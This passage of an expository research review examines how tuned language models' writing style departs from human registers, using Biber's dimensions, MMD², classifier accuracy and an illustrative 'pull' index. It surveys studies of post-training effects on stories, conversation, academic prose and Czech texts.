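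The distance between two human registers would be a more informative point of comparison. Readers can better judge the size of a mismatch if they know, for example, that a model's conversations are as far from real conversation as short stories are. Li and colleagues' figures nearly allow this comparison. The largest MMD² between their human collections was 0.61, and the MMD² between the fully trained model's *New Yorker* continuations and the originals was 0.52. However, each comparison used a different σ, so the two values are only roughly comparable.

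### Classifier accuracy and variance

Another approach is to train a classifier on the feature counts and see how often it can tell human from model texts it has not seen before. With equal numbers of each, 50% means that it is guessing. The result is easy to grasp, but it is a poor measure of size. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is:

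> accuracy = Φ(d ÷ 2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. A gap of two standard deviations gives 84% accuracy and a gap of four gives 98%, so larger gaps can barely raise it further. One feature that is half a standard deviation off gives only 60%, but 16 independent features of that kind together give 84%. High accuracy may therefore come from one large difference or many small ones.

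It also depends on the classifier. When Reinhart and colleagues tried to pick out texts by Llama base models, a method that only adds up features reached about 75%, and one that can also use combinations of features did better. Classifiers trained on the base models' texts also transferred badly, falling to 50% on scientific abstracts generated by GPT-3.5. Both the model and the register had changed, so we can't tell from this test which change caused the drop.

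Variance covers something that accuracy leaves out, namely whether the model's texts differ from one another as much as people's do. The measure is a ratio:

> relative variance = total variance of the model's texts ÷ total variance of the human texts

Nieth and colleagues add up the variances of the 67 features, and Li and colleagues do the same with the coordinates of each story's average style. If the model's total divided by the human total is below 1, the model's texts are more alike than the human ones. This is not surprising when one model is compared with hundreds of authors, so Li and colleagues also compared five continuations of the same opening with one another, before and after post-training. That comparison doesn't involve human authors. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove success, because a model's texts can vary as much as human texts and still all be unlike them.

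### Three patterns behind a mismatch

None of these measures shows where a model's texts have moved to. A model whose conversations are too informational may be making any of three errors.

In a constant offset, the model adjusts to each register as people do, but all its texts are off by the same amount. In shrinking, it moves every register towards the middle, so that its conversation and its academic prose are more alike than people's. In a pull, it moves every register towards the prose it writes as an assistant. For one dimension:

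> constant offset: model = human + c
>
> shrinking: model = average of all registers + s × (human − average of all registers)
>
> pull: model = human + p × (assistant − human)

The next table applies each formula to Dimension 1. The human scores are Biber's rounded averages, and the other values are invented. The offset c is −10, s is 0.4, p is 0.6, and the assistant's ordinary answers score −10.

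| Register | Human texts | Constant offset | Shrinking | Pull towards the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 35 | 25 | 20 | 8 |
| Personal letters | 20 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Fiction | −1 | −11 | 5 | −6 |
| Academic prose | −15 | −25 | 0 | −12 |

Conversation and letters score too low in all three columns, so the errors can't be distinguished by studying casual registers alone. A pull lowers the score for fiction, while shrinking raises it. An offset lowers the score for academic prose, while a pull raises it slightly because people's academic prose is even more informational than the assistant's answers.

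The table also shows that errors can cancel when averaged over a mixed corpus. In the shrinking column, every register is wrong, yet the average shift is zero. Milička and colleagues' b would not detect these errors if the corpus held equal numbers of each kind of text, but their plots of individual texts would show them.

Only the pull is specific to carry-over. A constant offset might reflect a stylistic habit, such as frequent semicolons, or a tagger that handles one group of texts differently. Shrinking might occur in any model that has not clearly identified which register to write in and so stays near the middle. Li and colleagues have clear evidence of convergence. The human story collections are 0.61 apart, while the trained model's versions of them are at most 0.01 apart. But the study compares stories only with other stories, so it cannot show whether the model's versions converge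 on something like the assistant's prose or just on average fiction.

Shrinking and a pull are also more similar than they look in the table. Both reduce a 10-point difference between two human registers to 4 points. They differ only in the point the registers converge on, which is about 10 for shrinking and −10 for the pull. A model that shrinks its registers and also has an offset of about −12 would reproduce the last column exactly. Such a coincidence is less likely with six dimensions, because the point of convergence would have to match the assistant's prose on all of them.

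### An illustrative pull index

How far a model has gone towards its assistant prose can be expressed as a fraction. The index below is an illustration and not a published measure:

> pull = (model − human target) ÷ (assistant default − human target)

Human conversation scores 35, the assistant's answers score −10, and the model's attempt at conversation scores 8. The attempt is 27 points below the target, and the assistant's default is 45 points below it:

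> pull = (8 − 35) ÷ (−10 − 35) = −27 ÷ −45 = 0.6

The value here is 0.6, which means that the model's conversation scored 60% of the way from the human average to its ordinary answers. A value of 0 would mean that it matched the human average, and 1 that it scored the same as its ordinary answers. A negative value would mean that it had overshot the human average, for example by sounding more casual than people do.

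The researcher would measure the assistant default separately by asking the same model ordinary questions, ideally on the topics of the conversations, and scoring answers long enough to give stable counts. Headings and bullet points would have to be removed first because they might cause tagging errors. Answers about recipes and answers about tax law will score differently, so the default is a range, which makes the index uncertain too.

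A single index of 0.6 does not identify a pull, because a constant offset or shrinking can also give a positive index. For conversation, the offset in the table would give 0.22 and the shrinking 0.33. Only comparing the index across registers distinguishes them from a pull. Under the pull, the index is 0.6 in every row, whereas under the offset it ranges from 0.22 for conversation to −2 for academic prose.

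Unfortunately, the index is least reliable when the target is close to the assistant's default, as it is in the rows that would settle the question. Human academic prose is only 5 points from the default, so if chance moves the model's average by 3 points, the index changes by 0.6. For conversation, the same shift changes it by less than 0.07. If target and default coincide, the formula divides by zero. A model may also do well in a register only because its default happens to be suitable there. Li and colleagues interpret their smaller gaps for amateur stories as a sign that those stories were already close to where training pushes the model.

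The index also extends to several dimensions. The researcher divides each dimension by its standard deviation, treats the scores as points in a six-dimensional space, and measures how far the model has moved along the straight line from the human target to the assistant default:

> pull = (m − h) · (a − h) ÷ ‖a − h‖²

Here m, h and a are the points for the model's attempt, the human target and the assistant default, and the dot is the scalar product. Any part of the model's error that lies off that line is a different kind of mismatch, and a careful study would report it separately.

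### Changing the character

Even if the index were steady across many registers and dimensions, there would be another possible explanation. An assistant's answers are much like other informational writing, such as encyclopaedia articles and company websites, so a model that falls back on generic web prose when unsure would produce nearly the same results as one that falls back on its character. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving the model a different character and checking whether its attempts at other registers shift with it.

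A researcher could do this easily with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue the same texts under a one-line prompt and under the long prompt that ChatGPT used at the time, and the style changed considerably. But a model that has just read that it should be cheerful may write a cheerful story because it takes the prompt as an instruction about the story. Training the character into the model avoids this ambiguity, because the request for the story can then stay the same word for word.

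Suitable models already exist. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained 11 characters into each of three small open models and released the trained models. One character is nonchalant and keeps its advice simple, another is poetic, and another is precise and fond of mathematical analogies. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model then acted out the character to produce preferred replies, and the small model's usual replies served as the rejected ones. In a further round, the small model trained on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself. The training had little or no effect on general abilities. This matters because a damaged model might write odd conversations for reasons unrelated to character.

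Suppose the nonchalant version's ordinary answers score 10 on Dimension 1 instead of −10. If the pull of 0.6 comes from the character, the model's attempt at conversation should rise from 8 to 20:

> 35 + 0.6 × (10 − 35) = 20

The nonchalant model's academic prose should rise from −12 to 0, which is much too chatty for a journal. The model should therefore get better at conversation and worse at academic prose, with the prompts and the human texts unchanged. If its conversations stayed at 8, the assistant persona would not be the cause of that score.

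The comparison also yields a better estimate of the pull than the index does:

> pull due to character = change in the attempt ÷ change in the default = (20 − 8) ÷ (10 − (−10)) = 0.6

The formula no longer includes the human target, so it works even where the target and default are close. For academic prose the result is again 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. The formula can also separate the part of a mismatch due to character from the part due to other causes. If conversation had risen only to 12, the fraction would be 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, and only a third of the original pull would be due to character.

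The nonchalant model is an imperfect control because it has also trained on many casual replies, and that practice might improve its conversations whatever character the replies expressed. Training a third copy on the same amount of casual text with no assistant in it would show how much practice alone improves them. Maiya and colleagues also started from models that were already tuned, so the new character may retain traces of the original assistant. Training both characters from the same base model would avoid this, if resources allow.

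Both copies should also be trained in the same context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how far a trained behaviour spreads beyond the context in which the model learned it, and relates this to the persona that the context evokes and that persona's relationship to the model's default. If one copy learned its character under a special system prompt and the other without one, they might differ in how far the character spreads as well as in what it is like.

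A more rigorous version of the experiment would vary the strength of the character as well as its kind. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) has a design for this. It fine-tunes models on replies that show a persona in one domain, under many different training settings, then uses another language model to judge how often the persona appears in other domains. An experiment on register would use dimension scores instead of the judge. The shift in a model's conversations should then be proportional to the change in its ordinary answers, small for a faintly nonchalant model and large for a thoroughly nonchalant one.

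## What register studies have found in language models

Most of the evidence on whether language models change register as people do comes from four studies. Three of them, by Reinhart and colleagues, Milička and colleagues, and Nieth and colleagues, appeared earlier as examples of the methods. The fourth, *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had models finish social media posts from richer and poorer communities.

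| Study | Models | Human texts | What the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3 | two collections of 12,000 texts each | the first 500 words |
| Milička and colleagues | 16, including GPT-4.5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 500 in English, 676 in Czech | the first 500 words |
| Nieth and colleagues | seven tuned open models | 600 in each of five registers | a description of the situation |
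| Bassignana and colleagues | Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-5 | 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions | the first 25 words |

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and the newest models in the table, such as GPT-5, in 2025, so these results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

All four studies found that tuned models write differently from people. They are less clear about how the difference varies across registers, which would distinguish a constant offset, shrinking and a pull towards the assistant's prose.

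### Dense grammar and literary words

Reinhart and colleagues' main collection covers academic prose, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. Their second collection comes from a standard corpus of American English and serves as a check on the first. In the main collection, GPT-4o used four constructions much more often than people did. The column headed d gives the gap in standard deviations.

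| Construction | Invented example | GPT-4o's rate ÷ human rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she put down the phone" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he was late surprised nobody" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "cancellation" for "cancel" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "warm and careful" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

The tuned Llama models showed the same patterns in a milder form, while the Llama base models stayed close to the human rates. The models with 70 billion parameters wrote in much the same way as those with 8 billion. A classifier that sorted texts into seven groups, one for human writing and one for each model, was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it labelled only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

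Nieth and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models with a different kind of prompt. In all five registers, their models used longer words than people did and, with few exceptions, more participial clauses, nominalisations and adjectives before nouns. This agreement makes it unlikely that either prompt design created the pattern. The dense style does not fully match academic prose, though, because GPT-4o used passives with no agent, such as "the samples were heated", about half as often as people did, and academic writers use them often.

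The models' vocabulary leans towards sentimental fiction. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, 155 times as often. Such words would be unremarkable in a novel, but Reinhart and colleagues point out that they look odd because the models also use them in genres where people don't. They seem unlikely to come from the assistant's usual voice, since tasks such as explaining a tax form don't call for "camaraderie". The models' grammar leans towards informational writing instead, so the grammar and vocabulary may have different causes.

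One word on the list, "continuation", does come straight from the assistant. The two tuned Llama models used it 29 and 52 times as often as people did, at least partly because some of their texts opened with "Here is the continuation of the text". That sentence would be out of place in the middle of a podcast interview, for example.

The counts leave out other direct evidence of this kind, because Reinhart and colleagues dropped every text that any of the models had refused or failed to continue properly. A refusal to continue a crime novel, for example, would be an extreme case of carry-over. The dropped texts made up 31% of the main collection and 20% of the second. These are not refusal rates, because they include texts dropped when an answer was too short or a base model failed. One base model wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document. Even in the remaining texts, the tuned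 models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

### Writing as if to a stranger

Milička and colleagues describe the difference using Biber's dimensions. In English, most models shifted the texts towards informational production (Dimension 1), explicit reference (Dimension 3) and non-abstract information (Dimension 5). The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent and often very large. Scores on Dimensions 2 and 6 barely changed.

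The study lists the two ends of Dimension 3 in the reverse of Biber's order, which may make the direction of the shift unclear. Reinhart and colleagues' counts support the reported direction. GPT-4o used nominalisations and phrasal coordination each about twice as often as people did, and both features raise Biber's score for explicit reference. GPT-4o also avoided passives, which fits the shift on Dimension 5.

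The steady scores on Dimension 2 are weaker evidence that models tell stories as people do. Participial clauses and past-tense verbs both raise this narrative score. The models Nieth and colleagues studied used more participial clauses than people and, in most cases, fewer past-tense verbs, so the two differences could cancel out in the score.

Explicit reference suits a reader who shares no context with the writer. Someone writing to a stranger has to specify which dinner and which evening, where a friend could just write "tonight". An assistant mostly answers strangers, so a habit of spelling things out could plausibly carry over into other contexts. Another possible explanation is that a model continuing a text has no place or time of its own for "here" or "tonight" to refer to. That can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 was in the same position and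 did very well on this dimension.

OpenAI had not tuned davinci-002, but according to Milička and colleagues it was also the last model whose training data contained no text from earlier language models. Either difference from the later models could explain its good score. The base version of Llama 3.1, which is much newer, came closest to people overall, with an average shift comparable to the difference between the two halves of a human text.

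The researchers print one memoir with two of its continuations. In the memoir, the writer reflects on how she used to say "Hope so!" as an apology in advance. Llama's continuation keeps her plain, self-questioning style. GPT-4.5's describes hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving", then introduces a husband called Derek who has caught the virus. GPT-4.5's version reads as an overwritten memoir and doesn't sound much like an assistant.

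### Conversation, stories and academic prose

In Nieth and colleagues' study, all seven models lay outside the human range in all five registers. Conversation was the worst case relative to the baseline, with distances many times larger than for how-to articles, but distances in different registers are on different scales, as explained earlier. Their classifiers, trained on the same features, allow a better comparison because each had equal numbers of human and model texts.

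| Register | Human texts | Classifier accuracy | Closest to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | recordings of British speakers | 98.8% | Qwen models |
| News | BBC articles | 95.4% | Qwen models |
| Academic prose | introductions to language-technology papers | 95.1% | Apertus 70B |
| Stories | posts on a Reddit writing forum | 92.3% | Qwen models |
| How-to articles | wikiHow | 92.0% | Apertus 70B |

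If the scores followed bell curves, the accuracy would correspond to a gap of about 4.5 standard deviations for conversation and about 2.8 for how-to articles. A single classifier for all five registers reached only 88.1% accuracy, so the features that identify a model's text depend partly on the register. The ranking of the models also varied by register. The two Qwen models came closest to human text in three registers, although neither has more than 32 billion parameters and two of the other models have 70 billion.

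In conversation, every model scored as less involved than people on Dimension 1. The models also overused constructions like "with whom", which are rare in casual speech. But some of that gap comes from comparing recorded speech with a written script.

The similar results across prompts don't rule out an effect of the prefilled opening, "Certainly, here is my answer:". At least one of the four alternative prompts replaced it with "Sure, here is my answer:", which is just as typical of an assistant.

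Noun counts distinguish the possible patterns better. Compared with people, the models used more nouns in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in academic papers. A constant offset would have moved all four counts in the same direction. In academic papers, all the models except Apertus also wrote more narrative prose than the human authors. Both results suggest the registers are converging, as they would under shrinking or a pull. Word length looks more like an offset, since the models used longer words in every register. A pull could also produce that, but only if the assistant's ordinary answers contain longer words than research papers do.

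How-to articles have the lowest classifier accuracy in the table, but stories are only 0.3 percentage points higher, and academic papers are easier to identify than either. This only partly fits the idea that models converge on an assistant's explanatory prose, which predicts that how-to articles would be the easiest register for them to imitate and that stories would be harder than academic papers. The order may partly reflect how much human writing varies within each register. Introductions to research papers resemble one another, so a classifier can pick up a small difference there that would be lost among Reddit stories.

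The variation among the models' own texts doesn't settle the question either. In four registers their texts differed from one another less than people's did, much as Li and colleagues found for fiction. In conversation they differed more, which would be surprising if a single assistant voice came through every time. Human conversations may be alike in grammar whatever the topic, whereas a scripted conversation about politics may read quite differently from one about dinner.

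Nieth and colleagues print several openings for a story about a Jeep that has ended up in a rooftop office. The human version is a silly dialogue in which a student gives a police officer an explanation involving leftover pizza. It has two adjectives before nouns and no nominalisations, while Gemma 12B's version has ten such adjectives and two nominalisations. In Gemma's version, a lawyer's brain "felt like a rusty tricycle, spinning uselessly", and the building has "surprisingly resilient foliage". Like GPT-4.5's memoir, it suits the genre but is too ornate.

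Milička and colleagues found something similar when they compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues text and one tuned for chat. Fiction differed between the versions on the first two dimensions, while press, academic and miscellaneous texts stayed roughly the same. The researchers write that fiction, which usually lies at the opposite end from informational writing, became "even more skewed". This seems to mean that it moved further away from informational prose, in which case the chat version exaggerated fiction instead of making it more like an assistant's answers. A pull toward such answers could explain why the other texts changed little, since they already resemble them, but it would not explain this shift in fiction.

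This is also not a clean comparison between a base model and a tuned one, because OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to both versions. The text-continuing version's results were also erratic. It did very well when the researchers let it choose words with its natural randomness, but came second to last when they made it always choose the most likely word. That setting made no systematic difference for most other models.

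The tuned version of Llama 3.1 fails differently. It continued many texts reasonably well, but its continuations of a group of others all scored about −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4, although the human originals differed widely. A score of −30 is twice as far towards the informational end as Biber's average for academic prose. The cluster might reflect a fixed house style, but a stock reply or a repeated paragraph would produce the same pattern, so someone would have to read the texts to tell which it is.

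None of the four studies scored the same models' ordinary answers to users, so nobody can yet check whether the registers are converging on the style of those answers or on something else.

### Examples, instructions and system prompts

In Nieth and colleagues' runs, adding human examples mostly brought small improvements, although a few examples should help a model that merely lacks information about the register. The exception was Llama 8B, which started far from the human texts in stories and news and moved much closer with examples. In conversation, it did better with one example than with two or three. No model reached the human range in any register.

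Bassignana and colleagues found that asking for a matching style had little effect either. The results were nearly the same whether the prompt only asked the model to complete the post or also asked it to keep the style, tone and diction of the opening. A third prompt, which also stated whether the writer had a lower or upper socioeconomic status, changed the texts considerably, though often by exaggerating the difference between the two groups.

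Milička and colleagues came closest to switching the assistant persona on and off. They compared texts written under ChatGPT's long system prompt from November 2023, which identifies the model as ChatGPT, with texts written under a one-line request. The long prompt changed the style so much that GPT-3.5's texts resembled those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than the texts GPT-3.5 wrote under the short prompt.

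The two runs differed in where the request to continue the text appeared, as well as in the persona. ChatGPT's prompt doesn't include such a request, so the researchers had to add one after each passage. In the other run, the request came before the passage. A model may treat an instruction differently when it comes last, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the persona. Putting the request after the passage in both runs would have removed this difference.

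Even if the persona caused the change, the change doesn't look like a pull. It was about equally large for all types of text, whereas a pull would move a love story further than a research article. The results also differed by language, with GPT-3.5 under the long prompt ranking near the bottom in English but in the top quarter in Czech. The Czech ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the other models did badly in Czech.

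### Czech

No model imitated Czech texts as well as the best ones imitated English. Claude 3 Opus had the best overall score (B, where lower is better) in Czech, at close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. The size of the Czech corpus and its extra dimensions account for only a small part of that gap. Some models, including DeepSeek v3 at one setting, missed the human style on all eight dimensions in Czech, while no model missed it on all six in English.

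As in English, the models tended to err in the same direction as one another. Their Czech was more cohesive, more general, more forward-looking and more factual than the human texts, kept more to one theme, and marked the addressee less. Most of these traits would fit a tidy explanatory answer. The weaker marking of the addressee is harder to explain this way, because an assistant is talking to a user and might be expected to address the reader too much. The models did fairly well on the dimension that separates spontaneous from prepared language, and had no common bias on it.

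The Czech results cannot show what post-training contributed. Davinci-002 and the base version of Llama failed to produce usable Czech, often repeating fragments or reverting to English. That left only the comparison between the two versions of GPT-3.5, which has the drawback already described. Milička and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small share of Czech in the training data, which could make a model clumsy in every register regardless of its character.

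### Posts from richer and poorer communities

Bassignana and colleagues tested whether models adjust to the difference between posts from poorer and richer communities, which is finer than the difference between conversation and academic prose. To find posts from poorer communities, they searched for words such as "poverty" and "frugal", which led to forums like r/povertyfinance. For richer communities they searched for pastimes such as golf and sailing, since wealthy people seldom discuss their wealth. They compared the models' completions with the original posts on 94 measures, of which 67 were Biber's features and the rest were mostly counts of word classes and measures of length.

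On Reddit, 31 of the measures differed reliably between the two groups of human writers. The models reproduced some of these differences, such as the greater use of pronouns and adverbs in posts from poorer communities, but missed others. Richer people used longer words, but the models used words of similar length for both groups until the third prompt, which named the group. With that prompt, all four models exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than poorer people did and longer words than richer people did. In the YouTube captions, the models reversed the human pattern in the use of contractions.

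The most assistant-like habit in these results is writing at length. Gemma and GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as the human authors under every prompt. Mistral and Qwen wrote less, but they made the richer group's posts longer, whereas richer people actually wrote shorter posts.

The human differences that the models were supposed to reproduce are often very small. On one standard scale of reading difficulty, posts from the poorer communities require 7.04 years of schooling and those from the richer ones 7.18. The search terms also mix status with purpose, which Halliday would call variation by user and variation by use. Someone asking how to make a budget last until Friday would write differently from someone comparing golf clubs even if they earned the same, because their situations differ.

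The study's best-known conclusion, that models imitate richer communities better, depends on one model. An additional test on Reddit gave only Gemma, not the other three models, openings of 20, 40, 60 or 80 words. Longer openings changed Gemma's style only a little, and with 80 words it fitted the richer group somewhat better.

### The models of 2026

There appears to be no available study that applies Biber's features across several registers to the leading models of late 2026, but narrower studies show that some earlier results are out of date. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) gave six recent models the same essay questions that another team had given six older models in 2024, on subjects such as climate change and false health information. When they statistically analysed the most common words in the health essays, the main axis separated the two generations almost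 perfectly. The only model from the recent set that fell on the older side was Mistral Nemo, which dates from 2024.

The older models used long noun phrases and words such as "individuals" and "information". The newer ones used "because", "not" and "but" more often and addressed the reader more directly. If an assistant's ordinary prose has become less noun-heavy, drifting towards it in conversation should do less harm than it did in GPT-4o. Rudnicka and Juzek's data cannot confirm this, because all their texts answer essay questions and have no matching human essays.

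The newer models also differ greatly from one another. In the health essays, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 31 contractions per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used 1.2, hardly more than GPT-4o two years earlier. Haiku opened as many as 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Both are the small models in their families, and larger ones may behave differently. Even so, these differences show that a result for one company's assistant may not hold for others.

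The most recent evidence on larger models comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026). For *Frontier models need only one text*, they collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked other models to name the source. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. According to its explanations and Gemini's, some habits appear in more than one kind of text. OpenAI's models hedge in both news and opinion pieces, and use proverb-like lines in both opinion pieces and stories. Claude stays balanced in news and treats the other side charitably in opinion pieces.

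One might expect a careful assistant to hedge and be even-handed, but these habits may not belong in an opinion piece. However, Desai and colleagues selected the traits that set one company's models apart from the others', which excludes any habit that all assistants share. They also cite a 2026 study by Clark and colleagues, which reported that the leading models share a dense style that people find harder to read. That would suggest the density Reinhart and colleagues measured has not disappeared.

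Recent models can also still be told apart from people in several kinds of writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports this for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, each of which wrote 2,500 texts across five domains. Vocabulary variety helped identify both models, but the other identifying features differed between them.

*Beating the Style Detector* (2026) tested how well models can copy one person's way of writing. A program scored how closely the style of each text matched other writing by that person. Claude Opus 4.7's texts scored higher than the versions people had edited themselves in 77% of 324 tasks, and GPT-5.5's did so in 79%. The edited versions are an easy standard to beat, since they may keep traces of the model that wrote the first draft, and copying a person's style is not the same as judging a situation. Still, the result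 suggests that the best current models can leave their default style when they have a sample of another one. It is weaker evidence about whether they do so unprompted, as the message to Sam would require.

Later studies will also have trouble finding human texts for comparison. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology and found it about seven times as often in papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. Three Claude models used the phrase significantly more often than the 2019 papers, but no more often than the 2026 papers. Whether Claude's use of it counts as a mismatch therefore depends on the year of the comparison texts.

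Some of those recent authors probably used language models. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) estimates that language models contributed to at least 16% of Korean abstracts published in the first eight months of 2026. It also found that the telltale words change with each generation of models, so "tapestry" and "camaraderie" may already be of little use for recognising a new one. Nieth and colleagues kept model-written text out of their human sample by using only texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but this means that they compared each new model with an older state of the language.

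## Where in training the mismatch arises, and what else could cause it

Researchers can't tell from a finished model's texts which part of its training produced a mismatch. They need copies of the model from successive stages of training, which few companies release. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these copies and the training data for its Olmo 3 models, so most of the evidence comes from that family.

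### The same stories at four stages

Li and colleagues gave the openings of human short stories to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The first was the base model, and the other three were each saved after a further stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used pairs of replies to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

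Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from workshops with 28 recruited writers, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The tuned checkpoints also received an instruction to keep "the same tone, style, and narrative voice". The table gives the distance in style (MMD²) between the continuations and the human endings.

| Checkpoint | *New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
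|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Post-training doubled the distance from *New Yorker* fiction but reduced the distance from the workshop stories. These figures fit a model that has settled on one way of telling a story, close to amateur fiction, and uses it whatever the opening. A model that had only become worse at fiction should have moved away from all three sources. The distances between sources mentioned earlier also fit this explanation, since they were at most 0.61 among the human texts and at most 0.01 among the final model's continuations.

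This is the clearest evidence so far that tuned models lose the ability to adapt. The checkpoints share their pre-training, continued the same openings, and had to match different styles across the three sources. With *The New Yorker* alone, a failure to adapt would look the same as the ordinary difficulty of writing literary prose.

However, Li and colleagues don't give the distance between sources for the base model, so we can't conclude from the 0.01 alone that post-training caused the convergence. Their results on emotion help with this question. A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence, and the table gives the percentage of sentences that expressed surprise, curiosity or conflict. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest percentages among the three sources.

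| Writer | *New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.0 | 26.5 | 23.2 | 17.8 |
| Base | 79.2 | 44.9 | 33.4 | 45.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 36.6 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| After preference training | 22.0 | 20.3 | 18.4 | 3.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.7 | 19.5 | 17.3 | 3.4 |

The base model distinguished between the sources more sharply than people did. After fine-tuning, the difference was still most of the size of the human one, and preference training then removed most of what remained. So the convergence arose in post-training, at least for emotion.

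### The base model was not human-like either

The base model's *New Yorker* continuations varied about six times as much in style as the human endings, and 47% of their sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% for people. Some of this text may have been close to nonsense, since the continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the originals. Li and colleagues also set the sampling temperature to 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen. That probably harms a base model more, because its probabilities are more spread out. When they compared equal numbers of sentences from every text, the base model's stylistic variety fell to 2.5 times the human level.

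Post-training therefore corrected some faults and caused others. Li and colleagues write that the final model was further from people than the base model on conflict, on surprise and curiosity, and on neutral narration. Their figures support this only for neutral narration, and only by a small margin. On all three measures, the fine-tuned checkpoint was the closest to people, and preference training then overshot the human level.

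The step from the base model to the fine-tuned one is also the hardest to interpret, because only the tuned checkpoints received the instruction, in chat format. The instruction alone greatly reduced the base model's variety of style on *New Yorker* stories. Well over half of the rise in style distance occurred at this step, but it is unknown how much of that was due to the prompt. The rise from 0.41 to 0.53 during preference training is more reliable evidence, because the prompt stayed the same.

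The prompt also can't explain a change in how stories move from sentence to sentence. People dwell on one thing and then jump to another. In one of the human stories, the narrator is drinking with friends at a pub, and then it is election day. The final model's version stays in the pub and develops a single plan. By the end of post-training, this unevenness had fallen by 22% relative to people, whereas adding the instruction to the base model's prompt slightly raised it.

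Comparisons of base and tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models gave a similar result for emotion. Surprise, curiosity and conflict fell after tuning in all nine cases. The style of all three tuned models was further from *The New Yorker* than that of their base versions, and closer to the workshop stories. Variety of style changed less consistently, and in Llama it rose for both amateur sources.

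No readers took part in the study, so it can't show whether people would find the final model's stories flatter or whether they would mind.

### Other causes and what they predict

Li and colleagues describe their results as geometry, meaning that the results show where the texts moved but not why. The trained character is one of several possible causes.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
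| Trained character | Texts move towards the assistant's own habits, and move elsewhere if developers train a different character |
| Task-like training data | The mismatch starts with fine-tuning and shrinks when the data include other kinds of writing |
| Preference for familiar text | The mismatch grows in preference training and runs towards whatever is most typical |
| General loss of variety | Answers become more alike on every task, including code and maths |
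| Chat format | The same model writes differently when the prompt has no chat markup |
| Prompts that ask for exposition | Base models show the same mismatch on the same prompts, and it disappears when the human texts are exposition too |

The emotion results only partly fit the first row. Sentences expressing anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust fell to 7.7% in the final model's *New Yorker* continuations, as might be expected of a courteous assistant. A warm assistant might also be expected to express more affection, gratitude, joy or approval, but such sentences made up 5.6%, slightly less than the 6.4% in the human endings. Fear and sadness were a little more common than in the human endings.

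### Chat format and task-like data

Chat systems surround each request with markers that identify the user's and the assistant's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked five tuned models to continue stories, either with these markers or with the instruction alone. In all 15 comparisons, the same model wrote more varied stories without the markers. For Llama 3 8B, removing them doubled the average difference in meaning between stories on one task, from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant" recovered only part of the variety.

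The last result makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the character. In training, the markers and labels always came before an assistant's reply, so they may narrow the range of stories because they evoke the assistant character.

Yun and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on a standard set of instructions and replies, once in chat format and once without any markup. If the markup were the only cause of the lost variety, the version trained without it should not have lost any. The table shows how varied each version's stories were on three tasks, and includes a version that had ordinary unformatted text mixed into its training.

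| Training and prompt | Longer stories | Short stories, task 1 | Short stories, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format in both | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Chat format in training, bare prompt | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| No markup in either | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| One third ordinary text in training | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

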